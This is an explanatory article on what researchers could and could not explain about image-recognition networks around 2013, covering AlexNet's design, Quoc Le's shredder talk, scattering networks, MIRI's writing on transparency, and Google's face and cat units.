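# What researchers could and could not explain about image-recognition networks around 2013

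## How the networks worked and what explaining them could mean

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. It has a stack of layers, each of which performs simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer below. Programmers choose the layout of the stack, and a training procedure uses labelled photographs to set the weights, the numbers that determine what the arithmetic does. The design existed long before it became famous. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace it to Fukushima's neocognitron, a layered model loosely based on cells in the visual cortex. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that by the late 1990s a document reader that used such a network was processing over a tenth of the cheques in the United States.

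Even so, most computer-vision researchers ignored these networks until an eight-layer one won the 2012 ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and it soon became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. A year later Zeiler and Fergus, who had just built a better network, wrote of such models in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that there was "no clear understanding of why they perform so well".

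Anyone with the file of AlexNet's weights could read every number in it and rerun every multiplication. Researchers with this full access still lacked some understanding of the network, and explaining what they lacked requires knowing what the multiplications are.

### From pixels to class scores

Objects are hard to recognise because pixel values are a poor guide to what is in a picture. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. No single weighted sum of pixels can group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. Before 2012, according to Hadji and Wildes, people usually dealt with this by designing a set of measurements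 by hand and then training a classifier on them. In a convolutional network, training produces the measurements as well.

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The basic operation on these grids is convolution, which uses a small block of weights called a filter. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the sum into a new grid. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. Each entry in the new grid belongs to one unit, a single computing element of the network. The new grid is called a feature map, and all its units share the same weights. According to LeCun and colleagues, they share weights because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere,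 so the same filter is useful everywhere. A layer has many filters, each of which produces its own feature map.

The next step is rectification, in which the program replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In symbols this is $f(z)=\max(0,z)$, and a unit that does it is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that image. Without a nonlinear step like this, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Older networks used smoother curves. Krizhevsky and colleagues rated one of these "very bad (slow to train)" on their contest slides and the ReLU "very good".

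Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. After several rounds of all this come the fully connected layers, in which nothing slides: every unit has its own weight for every number in the layer below. The last of these layers has one unit per category, and its outputs are the class scores. A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

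$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

### A six-by-six example

For example, a picture six pixels high and six wide might show a white post rising from the bottom edge, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The filter has $-1$ down its left side and $+1$ down its right.

```
image              filter
0 0 0 0 0 0        -1  0  1
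0 0 0 0 0 0        -1  0  1
0 1 1 0 0 0        -1  0  1
0 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 0
```

With the filter in the top left corner, its right-hand column lies on the pixels 0, 0, 1 and its left-hand column on 0, 0, 0, so the sum is 1. One step further down the sum is 2. One step to the right of the corner, the white pixel lies under a $-1$ instead, and the sum is $-1$. The filter fits in sixteen positions altogether (bias zero), and the three operations give:

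```
convolution        ReLU           max pooling, 2×2
1 -1 -1  0         1 0 0 0        2 0
2 -2 -2  0         2 0 0 0        3 0
3 -3 -3  0         3 0 0 0
3 -3 -3  0         3 0 0 0
```

The filter gives positive numbers along the post's left side, where dark turns to light from left to right. It gives negative numbers along the right side, which the ReLU sets to zero, so detecting right sides as well requires another filter. The pooled grid still shows that there is a left-hand edge in the left half of the picture, stronger lower down, but not exactly where. If the post moves one pixel to the right, the pooled grid stays the same. If it moves one more pixel, the grid changes to 2 2 in the top row and 3 3 in the bottom row. Pooling therefore makes the output less sensitive to position, but only slightly per layer and not evenly.

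### Training, and the gradient with respect to the input

In AlexNet, all the filters started as random noise. Dean's Google slides, *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*, describe training as a three-step loop: pick a random labelled example, run the network on it, and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to the label. The difficulty is all in the third step, which requires working out which of the millions of weights to raise and which to lower.

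The answer is to define a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and to compute for every weight $w$ the derivative $\partial L/\partial w$, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The list of all these derivatives is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

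where $\eta$ is the step size. Backpropagation is the method for getting the derivatives cheaply. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the top layer down, so that the derivatives for one layer come straight from those of the layer above, and a single backward pass serves for every weight in the network.

The same backward pass can continue through the first layer to the pixels. In this case the weights stay fixed, and the pass starts from a class score $S_c$ instead of the loss. The result is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which has one number $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$. Each number is the rate at which the score for class $c$ would change if only that pixel value changed by a tiny amount.

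In the post example, the top left pooled number, which is 2, can serve as the score. It comes from the filter position that covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 1 to 3, so only pixels under the filter's nonzero weights in that position can affect it. Its gradient is $+1$ for three pixels in column 3, $-1$ for three pixels in column 1, and 0 for the other thirty. The white pixels in column 2 have a gradient of zero even though they make up half of the post. One of the pixels with a gradient of $+1$ is black, since it lies just above the top of the post. It adds nothing to the score, but making it lighter would raise the score. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from how much each pixel contributed to the score, even in a network with nine weights.

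### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, sorted by the nouns of a lexical database called WordNet. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The yearly contest used part of it. In 2012, entrants had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and their programs then labelled 100,000 new photographs, with up to five guesses for each (ImageNet, 2012). The organisers allowed five because a photograph often contains several things and only one of them carries a label. The top-5 error is the share of images for which all five guesses are wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

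AlexNet's team entered as "SuperVision". The results table of ImageNet (2012) lists its error on 100,000 photographs as 16.4% with the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra images from the wider collection. The runner-up, a team called ISI, had an error of 26.2% using a weighted sum of classifiers that worked on four kinds of hand-designed measurement. LeCun and colleagues later wrote of "almost halving" the error, which slightly overstates a cut of 37%, or 41% with the extra data. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the 16.4% came from averaging five similar networks, and that a single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images. The margin is still very large by the contest's standards, since Dean lists the previous year's winner at 25.8%. Convolutional networks reduced the error to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.66% in 2014, when one human had an error of 5.1%.

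In the ImageNet organisers' analysis, SuperVision did better than ISI on nearly all the categories. Its largest lead was 52 percentage points, on weasels, while ISI's largest was 6 points, on fountains. SuperVision classified every Leonberg (a large dog) correctly, but only 31% of ladles.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Max pooling over 3×3 neighbourhoods follows the first, second and fifth layers. The first two layers also scale down each activation when units in neighbouring maps are strongly active at the same place. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) lists the size of every layer, and multiplying out these figures gives the number of weights. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because each filter covers a patch of units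 in the previous layer, and each of those units already covers a patch of its own.

| Layer | One filter covers | Filters or units | Size of each map | Receptive field (pixels) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 11×11×3 | 96 | 55×55 | 11×11 | 34,848 |
| Convolutional 2 | 5×5×96 | 256 | 27×27 | 51×51 | 614,400 |
| Convolutional 3 | 3×3×256 | 384 | 13×13 | 99×99 | 884,736 |
| Convolutional 4 | 3×3×384 | 384 | 13×13 | 131×131 | 1,327,104 |
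| Convolutional 5 | 3×3×384 | 256 | 13×13 | 163×163 | 884,736 |
| Fully connected 6 | 9,216 numbers | 4,096 | – | whole image | 37,748,736 |
| Fully connected 7 | 4,096 numbers | 4,096 | – | whole image | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected 8 | 4,096 numbers | 1,000 | – | whole image | 4,096,000 |

The convolutional layers have about 3.7 million weights and the fully connected layers have 58.6 million, so 94% of the weights are in the last three layers. The first of those three takes 9,216 inputs, which are the 256 maps of 6×6 left after the last pooling. The total of 62.4 million is a little above the 60 million that Krizhevsky and colleagues give, because the table ignores how they split the network across two graphics cards. A single card in 2012 had too little memory for the network, so they put half of the feature maps on each. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, a filter took input only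 from the maps on its own card, which halves the weights in those layers and brings the total down to 61.0 million.

They also quote 630 million connections. There are about ten times as many connections as weights because each convolutional weight is shared across hundreds or thousands of positions.

Training took about a week on the two cards. The main danger was overfitting, in which a network does well on the images it was trained on and badly on others. "It overfits a lot," according to the slides. To reduce overfitting, the team trained on random 224×224 crops of the 256×256 images and on their mirror images. They also used dropout, which sets each activation in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half every time a training example goes through.

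### What AlexNet's authors could show of its inside

A first-layer filter in AlexNet is a block of 11×11×3 weights, where the 3 stands for red, green and blue. A small colour picture has the same format, so one can rescale the weights to the range of pixel values and view the filter as an image. Among all patches of equal overall strength (the same sum of squared pixel values), the one that looks like the filter gives the largest weighted sum, so the image also shows the input to which the unit responds most strongly.

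Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 of AlexNet's first-layer filters. Most were striped patches at various angles and degrees of fineness, which respond to edges and gratings, although nobody had specified that they should. The others were blobs of colour. The 48 filters on one graphics card were largely insensitive to colour, and the 48 on the other were largely colour-specific. They attributed this split to the restricted connections between the cards, and reported that it happened in every training run, whatever random weights they started from, though which card got the colour filters could change. This makes the filters somewhat less useful as a basis for a theory of vision, because they partly reflect how the two cards were connected. Looking at the filters still had practical uses. Zeiler and Fergus saw that AlexNet's set had very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between,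 and took this as one sign that the layer needed a different design.

The method fails at the second layer. A filter there has 5×5×96 weights, or 5×5×48 with the split, and these multiply first-layer feature maps, which don't correspond to colours. One could print the filter as 96 grey squares, but to read them a person would have to keep in mind what each of the 96 maps responds to, and then do the same for 256 maps in the layer above. Multiplying the layers together would not translate the filter back to pixels either, because the ReLU and the pooling sit between them, and which values they pass on depends on the image. Zeiler and Fergus note that for this reason people who visualised features mostly stopped at the first layer, which in AlexNet holds about one weight in 1,800.

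"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" offers a different kind of evidence about the top of the network. It treats the 4,096 activations of the last layer before the class scores as the coordinates of a point and, for five test images, shows the training images whose points lay nearest. These neighbours mostly showed the same kind of thing as the test image, such as elephants for an elephant and dogs for a dog, in a variety of poses, and their raw pixel values were generally not close to those of the test image. They are good evidence that the network had dealt with the problem of the two Samoyeds somewhere between the pixels and layer 7, but they don't show how. The paper also reports that removing whole layers reduced accuracy.

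### Two meanings of "object detector"

In computer vision, an object detector normally draws boxes. Russakovsky and colleagues separate three tasks. Image classification means naming what is in the picture. Single-object localisation means naming it and drawing a box around one instance. Object detection means drawing a box around every instance of every target category, and an entry loses marks for missed objects and for boxes drawn where there is nothing. The contest added full detection only in 2013. In 2012 it had single-object localisation, in which a box counted as correct if it overlapped a human-drawn one by more than half, though the organisers call this task "detection" in their own analysis of 2012. The best detectors of that time relied on hand-designed features.

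Researchers who look inside networks also use the word "detector" for a single unit that responds to one kind of object. LeCun and colleagues, for example, call low-level features "oriented edge detectors" and say that later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Such a unit draws no boxes and has no list of right answers to be checked against. AlexNet's training labels applied only to the final scores, not to what any middle unit should respond to. Calling a middle unit a dog detector is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it means checking whether the unit also responds to things that are not dogs and whether it misses dogs. The contest routinely checks box-drawing systems for both kinds of error.

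### Four things one might want explained

The obvious way to find out what excites a given unit is to collect the images that activate it most and see what they have in common. For the small filter above, they would share a vertical edge that is dark on the left. Szegedy and colleagues point out that this approach came from older computer vision, where a single feature often had a plain meaning because a person had designed it to have one. It is unclear whether a unit in a trained network has such a meaning.

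One kind of explanation identifies which pixels mattered for a network's output on a single image. Researchers can take the gradient of the score, or cover parts of the picture and see whether the score falls. The two methods can disagree, as the white pixels in the middle of the post suggest, because "mattered" has more than one meaning. The question also matters in practice, because a classifier might label a boat correctly by relying on the water around it. Russakovsky and colleagues say that the localisation task was there to test whether programs learn the look of the object itself or of its surroundings.

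Explaining a network's mechanism means describing the steps by which its weights turn an image into an answer, in a form that a person can follow and check. Knowing what excites a unit is not enough to determine these steps. For example, a filter with $-3, 0, 3$ in its middle row and zeros elsewhere gives the same numbers as the edge filter on any long vertical edge, so pictures of such edges would not distinguish the two. But on a single white pixel under the right-hand end of the middle row, the edge filter gives 1 and the other gives 3. A person can see the difference by reading the nine weights of each filter. Nobody in 2013 could do the same for a single fourth-layer filter, which has 3,456 weights, each attached to a feature map that itself needs explaining. Szegedy and colleagues trace the difficulty to training, because backpropagation finds the computation automatically, without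 a designer who could explain it.

Understanding every weight in AlexNet would still not explain why the network works on new images, because that depends on how training arrives at weights that carry over to photographs outside the training set when it might have arrived at others. Krizhevsky and colleagues made a rough estimate: a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, while the network had 60 million weights to fix. On that count, the training data left room for many settings of the weights that fit the training images and fail on everything else. Crops, mirror images and dropout helped to avoid such settings, in the sense that results were worse without these techniques. People learned by trying, rather than from theory, how much the techniques helped and which arrangements of layers carried over better.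 In 2018, Hadji and Wildes still wrote that much of the field used these networks as "a black box that works".

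## The paper shredder talk of November 2013

On 15 November 2013 Quoc Le, a software engineer at Google, spoke about training very large neural networks on clusters of computers at MLconf, a machine-learning conference in San Francisco. One of his examples was the paper shredder, which Google's system could recognise in photographs, although he had failed to write a program to do so himself. Jack Clark reported in The Register, a technology news site, that Google "no longer understands" how its networks recognise things in photos, and other sites picked up the story.

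Le's quoted claim is narrower than that. FileHippo News' *Google's "Deep Learning" Computers Out-Smart The Creators*, a retelling that credits The Register, quotes him on feature engineering, which means choosing by hand which measurements (features) a program takes from an image. He called this "very complicated" for a shredder and said he "spent a lot of thoughts on it and couldn't do it". His colleagues did worse than the system when they looked at photographs of various shredders. Google therefore had the system learn the features from the training data.

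The reporter then concludes that Google's researchers can no longer explain how the system identifies certain objects, and that it seems to think independently of its makers. This doesn't follow from the quotations. Le said that he could not write the features, but in the quoted sentences he doesn't say whether he could explain the features that training had found. He may have said more on stage than the article quotes.

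Notes by someone who heard Le speak fit the narrower reading. In *MLConf 2013 notes (1)*, mjamesruggiero (2013) wrote that machine learning requires domain knowledge from human experts, and that it would be good to have machines create the features instead. Le objected partly to the expense. FileHippo News quotes him as saying that "for every single problem we have to hire domain experts". *Quoc Le, 32*, a 2014 profile in MIT Technology Review, describes the same impatience in his student days, when people still had to tell software to look for things like the shapes of noses. The abstract of the talk, Le's *Key ideas that enabled scaling deep learning algorithms* (2013), is mostly about size. It describes the network with 1.15 billion weights in which he and his colleagues had found face and cat units in 2012.

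Le's complaint about hand-made features was also ordinary. To his audience in San Francisco, it was the standard reason for using neural networks. *Deep Learning Tutorial* (LeCun and Ranzato, 2013), presented at a conference in Atlanta five months earlier, had defined the field by the same contrast between hand-made and trained features.

### Writing a program and explaining one

Le's failure to write a shredder recogniser is some evidence, but not proof, that one produced by training would have baffled him. If a few simple rules were enough to pick out a shredder, an engineer who spent a long time on the problem would probably have found them. But people often understand things they could not have invented. A chess player may look for a forced mate for an hour without finding it and then follow every move once someone shows it. A team can also build something that works without being able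 to explain how, as happened with AlexNet.

What people lacked was also quite specific. For a trained network like AlexNet, the position in 2013 was roughly this:

| What one might want to know | Did anyone know it? |
|---|---|
| The number of layers and their sizes | Yes, because people chose them |
| The rule that changes the weights in training | Yes |
| The value of every weight | Yes, in a file |
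| Every unit's activation for a given photograph | Yes, after running the network |
| How a tiny change in one pixel would affect a class score | Yes, after one backward pass |
| What a unit in a middle layer responds to in general | No |
| The steps from pixels to the answer "Leonberg" | Only as millions of multiplications |
| Why the weights also work on new photographs | No |

AlexNet's source code illustrates the difference. The Computer History Museum in California and Google, which owned the rights, released the 2012 version in March 2025 after five years of negotiations (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Anyone can now read the code Krizhevsky wrote, which specifies how the graphics cards carry out the layers' arithmetic and update the weights but contains no description of a dog.

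According to Hsu, Krizhevsky had already written a program called cuda-convnet and trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. He extended it for ImageNet, notably so that it could use more than one graphics card, and trained it again. Much the same code therefore produced two different recognisers, and AlexNet's ability to tell a Leonberg from other dogs came from the photographs. A programmer who studies every line of the code can learn how AlexNet got its weights, but not what the weights do. Even for the choices he made by hand, Krizhevsky relied a lot on trial and error. He spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, until it beat its competitors.

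### Features designed from theory

Le's failure with the shredder is only one case, so it is weak evidence that nobody can design good features. Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat at the École Polytechnique near Paris had already made a much more systematic attempt. Their paper *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) begins by listing questions about learned networks that nobody could answer from theory, such as why they need several layers, how many they need, and which filters and nonlinearities are best. People settled these questions mostly by experiment. The two mathematicians wrote down what good features ought to do and worked out a network that does it, instead of taking a trained network apart.

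They wanted features that stay the same when an object shifts and that change only a little when it bends. The features should not ignore bending altogether, because a handwritten 1 can bend into a 7. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of features of an image $x$, and let a deformation move the content at each point $u$ by a displacement $\tau(u)$, which gives the new image $L_\tau x(u)=x(u-\tau(u))$. The requirement is

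$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|\le C\,\|x\|\,\sup_u|\nabla\tau(u)|$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\nabla\tau$ measures how much the displacement varies from place to place, and so how strongly the image stretches or bends. If everything moves by the same amount, $\nabla\tau$ is zero and the features may not change at all.

The classical way to ignore position fails this test. It splits the image into regular waves (a Fourier transform) and keeps only the strength of each wave, which doesn't change when the image shifts. But if someone stretches the picture by 1%, a fine pattern that repeated 200 times across it now repeats about 198 times. The pattern's strength moves to a different frequency, so the two pictures no longer match frequency by frequency, even though they look the same to a person. Bruna and Mallat instead use wavelets, which are waves that die out after a few ripples. Each wavelet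 filter responds to a band of frequencies, and the band is wider for finer patterns, so 198 and 200 fall into the same band.

Their scattering network applies copies of a single wavelet in six directions and at several sizes. These filters resemble the striped patches that AlexNet learned in its first layer, but people chose them and they stay fixed. The network then takes the modulus of each filter's response, which keeps its size and discards its sign. Some nonlinear step is necessary because a wavelet's responses sum to zero over the whole image. If this step must also respect deformations, preserve the overall strength of the signal and never magnify a difference between two images, the modulus is essentially the only choice. Krizhevsky and colleagues, by contrast, had picked the ReLU because it made training fast.

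Averaging the results over a window of the image makes them insensitive to position, but it also discards information, which is the reason for a second layer. Suppose the first filter and the modulus give the numbers 4, 0, 0, 0 for a sharp edge and 1, 1, 1, 1 for an even texture. Both average to 1. A second filter might subtract from each number its left-hand neighbour (treating the row as a loop). With another modulus this gives 4, 4, 0, 0 for the edge and 0, 0, 0, 0 for the texture, and the averages are now 2 and 0. In the network's own terms, a second-layer feature is

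$$\big|\,|x\star\psi_1|\star\psi_2\,\big|\star\phi$$

where $\star$ is convolution, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are wavelets and $\phi$ is the averaging window.

For a network of $m$ layers with a window about $2^J$ pixels wide, there is a proof that the features satisfy

$$\|S(L_\tau x)-S(x)\|\le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\sup_u|\tau(u)|+\sup_u|\nabla\tau(u)|\right)$$

apart from a term that is negligible for smooth deformations. A wider window shrinks the part that depends on how far things moved, and what remains depends on how much they stretched. The theory also answers the question about depth. The signal's energy (its sum of squares) runs out as the layers go up, and on the photographs of Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of objects in 101 categories, the first three layers together with the plain average of the image captured about 99% of it. Two layers were enough in practice.

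How well does such a network recognise things? On the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, Bruna and Mallat compared it with a convolutional network that had learned all its filters. They tried two trainable classifiers on top of the fixed features. One describes each digit by its average features plus the main ways in which examples differ from the average, and assigns a new image to the digit with the closest description. The other, a support vector machine, fits a flexible boundary between the classes. These are the percentages of test digits that each system got wrong:

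| Training digits | Scattering, averages | Scattering, support vector machine | Learned convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With all the training data, the fixed filters made 43 mistakes on 10,000 digits and the learned ones made 53, a small gap. The comparison leaves out systems that also trained on artificially deformed digits. The lead with 300 examples matters more. The designers had built in the fact that a slightly bent 3 is still a 3, whereas the learned network had to learn this from examples. When they rotated the digits at random, the error was 4.4% for the fixed filters and 8.8% for a learned network. On photographs of 61 materials taken from different angles and in different light, the fixed filters had an error of 0.2%, compared with 1.53% for the best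 earlier method they cite. Neither of the earlier methods in that comparison was a learned convolutional network.

The two mathematicians wrote that collections of object photographs, such as Caltech-101, contain variation that a system has to learn from data. Two handwritten 3s differ mainly by shifts and bends, but an armchair and a kitchen stool differ in ways that bending can't account for. The mathematicians suggested keeping the first two layers fixed and training the layers above. A month after Le's talk, *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) extended the fixed part with wavelets that work across rotations and sizes. It reported good results on Caltech-101 and its larger successor, Caltech-256, though a third layer again brought no improvement.

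People could design excellent features for digits and textures, so Le's pessimism was wrong as a general rule, but in 2013 it held for everyday photographs at the scale of ImageNet. Researchers later wrote a small part of such a network, its curve detectors, by hand, but only in 2020 and 2021, after studying the ones that training had produced.

### Simpler systems with AlexNet's accuracy

In 2019 two groups matched AlexNet on ImageNet with designs that are easier to analyse. Zarka and colleagues kept the fixed scattering layers and trained a single dictionary of patterns and a classifier on top of them. The program approximates each list of scattering features by combining a few of these patterns. Brendel and Bethge built networks they called BagNets. A BagNet scores many small patches of a photograph for every class, each without regard to the rest of the picture, and averages the scores.

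If three patches have shredder scores of 6, 1 and −1, for example, the photograph's score is 2, and nearly all the evidence clearly came from the first patch. The gradient doesn't give an exact breakdown like this, as the white post in the six-by-six example showed. The averaging also ignores where the patches are, so a paper slot counts the same whether it is above the bin or below it.

A network can reach AlexNet's accuracy without learned filters in its first layers, since wavelets do as well. BagNets reach it without using how the distant parts of an object fit together. That is rather surprising, because in the usual account, which LeCun and colleagues give, later layers assemble parts into objects. AlexNet may still rely on both learned early filters and the arrangement of parts. The units in its top layers receive input from the whole image, so they could use overall shape. Two systems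 with equal error rates may not even fail on the same photographs, so finding out what AlexNet does requires examining it directly.

Both systems also rely on parts that were learned rather than written by hand. Zarka and colleagues learned their dictionary from ImageNet's labelled photographs, and the part of a BagNet that scores a patch is itself a deep network with millions of weights. We can know exactly how much a patch contributed to the answer without knowing why the network gave those pixels a score of 6.

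### The argument in AI safety

People who worried about the safety of future AI were discussing opacity before Le's talk, and more carefully than the press did afterwards. In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised what he called "one common view" in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The view is that testing a system from outside, as a black box, gives some confidence in it, and that further checks are possible if people can inspect how it works, but that many of the most useful methods in AI are among the hardest to inspect.

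Muehlhauser's quotations show that the complaint dates back to at least 1996. Whitby wrote that year that people can know that a neural network works, and test it on a number of cases, without knowing exactly how it works. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that developers learn little from inspecting the weights about why a network produced a certain result. Both were writing about networks far smaller than Google's. The Register's report was therefore wrong to say "no longer", because engineers had never been able to work out how such networks reached their results.

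The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that if a learning program uses a complicated neural network, "it may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it reached its judgments. They considered decision trees and Bayesian networks much more transparent. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, so an auditor can follow the branch that led to a particular answer. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them.

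Based on the common view, Muehlhauser recommended putting disproportionate effort into transparent methods and into tools that make opaque methods easier to inspect. Researchers could hardly switch to a transparent method for photographs in 2013, since even AlexNet's far less accurate runner-up relied on trained classifiers.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, takes more than understanding the program. Engineers have applied it to pacemakers and flight controls, but as Fox, another of the writers whom MIRI quotes, pointed out in 1993, the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate what may happen. A specification for a shredder recogniser would have to define, in terms of pixels, which images show a shredder, and that is very close to what Le could not write. Even a complete explanation of Google's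 network would not have supplied that definition, so his admission mattered for safety in a way that the headlines missed.

Muehlhauser had his own doubts about the common view, starting with whether a method stays transparent as it grows. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear which is easier with 100,000 of each. He added in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. Convolutional filters support his point about size. A person can read a filter with nine weights at a glance, but nobody in 2013 could read a third-layer filter of AlexNet, which does the same arithmetic with 2,304 weights.

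He also wondered whether categories such as "logic-based" predict transparency, given that different methods can express the same model. The scattering network is hard to sort this way. Nusser, whose 2009 work is the source of much of the common view, lists support vector machines alongside neural networks as hard to interpret. Yet Bruna and Mallat's best digit recogniser combined a support vector machine with features whose behaviour has been mathematically proven. Replacing the support vector machine with the classifier that uses averages, which can be described in a sentence, raised the error from 0.43% to 0.7%. That change could have made the recogniser more transparent for a modest loss of accuracy, without altering the underlying network.

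His last question was how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to view it. The interface made nearly all the difference for AlexNet's first-layer filters, because a reader can understand nothing from them as a list of numbers but a good deal from them as small colour pictures. For units whose weights don't form a picture, the post mentions in a footnote that one can search for the input that most excites a chosen unit. Andrew Ng had described this method in 2011 for a network that learned to reproduce its input images.

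## Google's face and cat units, 2012

Le had used this search before his talk. He and seven colleagues from Google and Stanford University trained a very large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. The search then produced a picture of a human face for one of the network's units and a cat's face for another. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, announced that one of the network's neurons had "learned to detect cats". *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiments behind the announcement. The cat unit tended to respond more to cats than to other things, but it would have made a poor cat detector.

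### Training without labels

The training set had 10 million colour frames, each 200 pixels square and chosen at random from a different video. To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran a standard face-finding program on 100,000 small patches of these frames. It found a face in fewer than 3% of the patches.

Training without labels requires a different goal. Le's network was an autoencoder, which means that training pushes it to reproduce its own input. In each stage, one set of weights $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into filter responses $W_1^Tx$, and another set $W_2$ turns the responses back into an approximation of the input. Training minimises

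$$\sum_i\left(\left\|W_2W_1^Tx^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^Tx^{(i)})^2}\right)$$

over all the training images $x^{(i)}$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\epsilon$ a small constant, and it makes the autoencoder "sparse". Each $H_j$ selects a small group of filter responses, which a pooling unit combines by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

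Suppose two filters respond to an image with 3 and 4. In separate groups they add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty, but in the same group they add only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Training therefore favours groups of filters that respond to the same images. The group's pooling unit outputs 5 here, and would also output 5 if the responses were 4 and 3, or 5 and 0. This makes the unit insensitive to small differences between images.

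After filtering and pooling, a third step evens out the contrast. It subtracts from each number a weighted average of its neighbours, then divides the result by their overall strength. The network has three stages, each with these three steps, so Le and colleagues call it nine-layered.

Each first-stage filter covers only 18×18 pixels, as in a convolutional network, but filters at different positions do not share weights, so the network is not strictly convolutional. Le and colleagues chose not to share weights partly because this seemed closer to biology and partly because it lets the network learn invariances other than invariance to position. The choice also made the network huge, with about a billion weights compared with about 10 million in other large networks. One copy ran on 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. Five copies each trained on a fifth of the images and exchanged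 updates through shared servers. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

### Finding the face unit with labelled images

Training does not identify which unit responds to faces, so Le and colleagues used labeled images to find it. Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, they found the lowest and highest activation on these images and placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. Under each threshold, an image counts as a face if the unit's activation is above it. They kept the best threshold for each unit and then the best unit in the network. They repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces, using test sets with the same proportion of target images.

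| Percentage of test images classified correctly | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit before any training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit of a one-layer network | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 random filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit of the full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

The random filters were patches of training images, and each filter's "activation" was its similarity to the test image. The best filter's score was more than halfway from the always-"no" score to the face unit's score.

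An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,770 mistakes, compared with 13,026 for always answering "no". The accuracy figure combines missed faces and false alarms, so we can't tell from it how many of each there were. The unit could have missed up to 52% of the faces, if every mistake was a missed face, or responded to up to 28% of the other pictures, if every mistake was a false alarm. For the cat unit, the corresponding limits are 72% of the cats and 39% of the other pictures.

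How often the face unit is wrong when it signals a face also depends on how common faces are. Suppose the unit is right on 81.7% of faces and on 81.7% of everything else. In the test set, 71% of the images it accepts are then faces. But at most 3% of the YouTube patches showed a face. Out of 1,000 patches with 30 faces, the unit would accept about 25 of the faces and about 178 of the 970 other patches, so seven out of eight acceptances would be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more faces. An accuracy of 81.7% on a test set that is one-third faces is much weaker than what "a face neuron" suggests, which is a unit that is active when there is a face and otherwise quiet.

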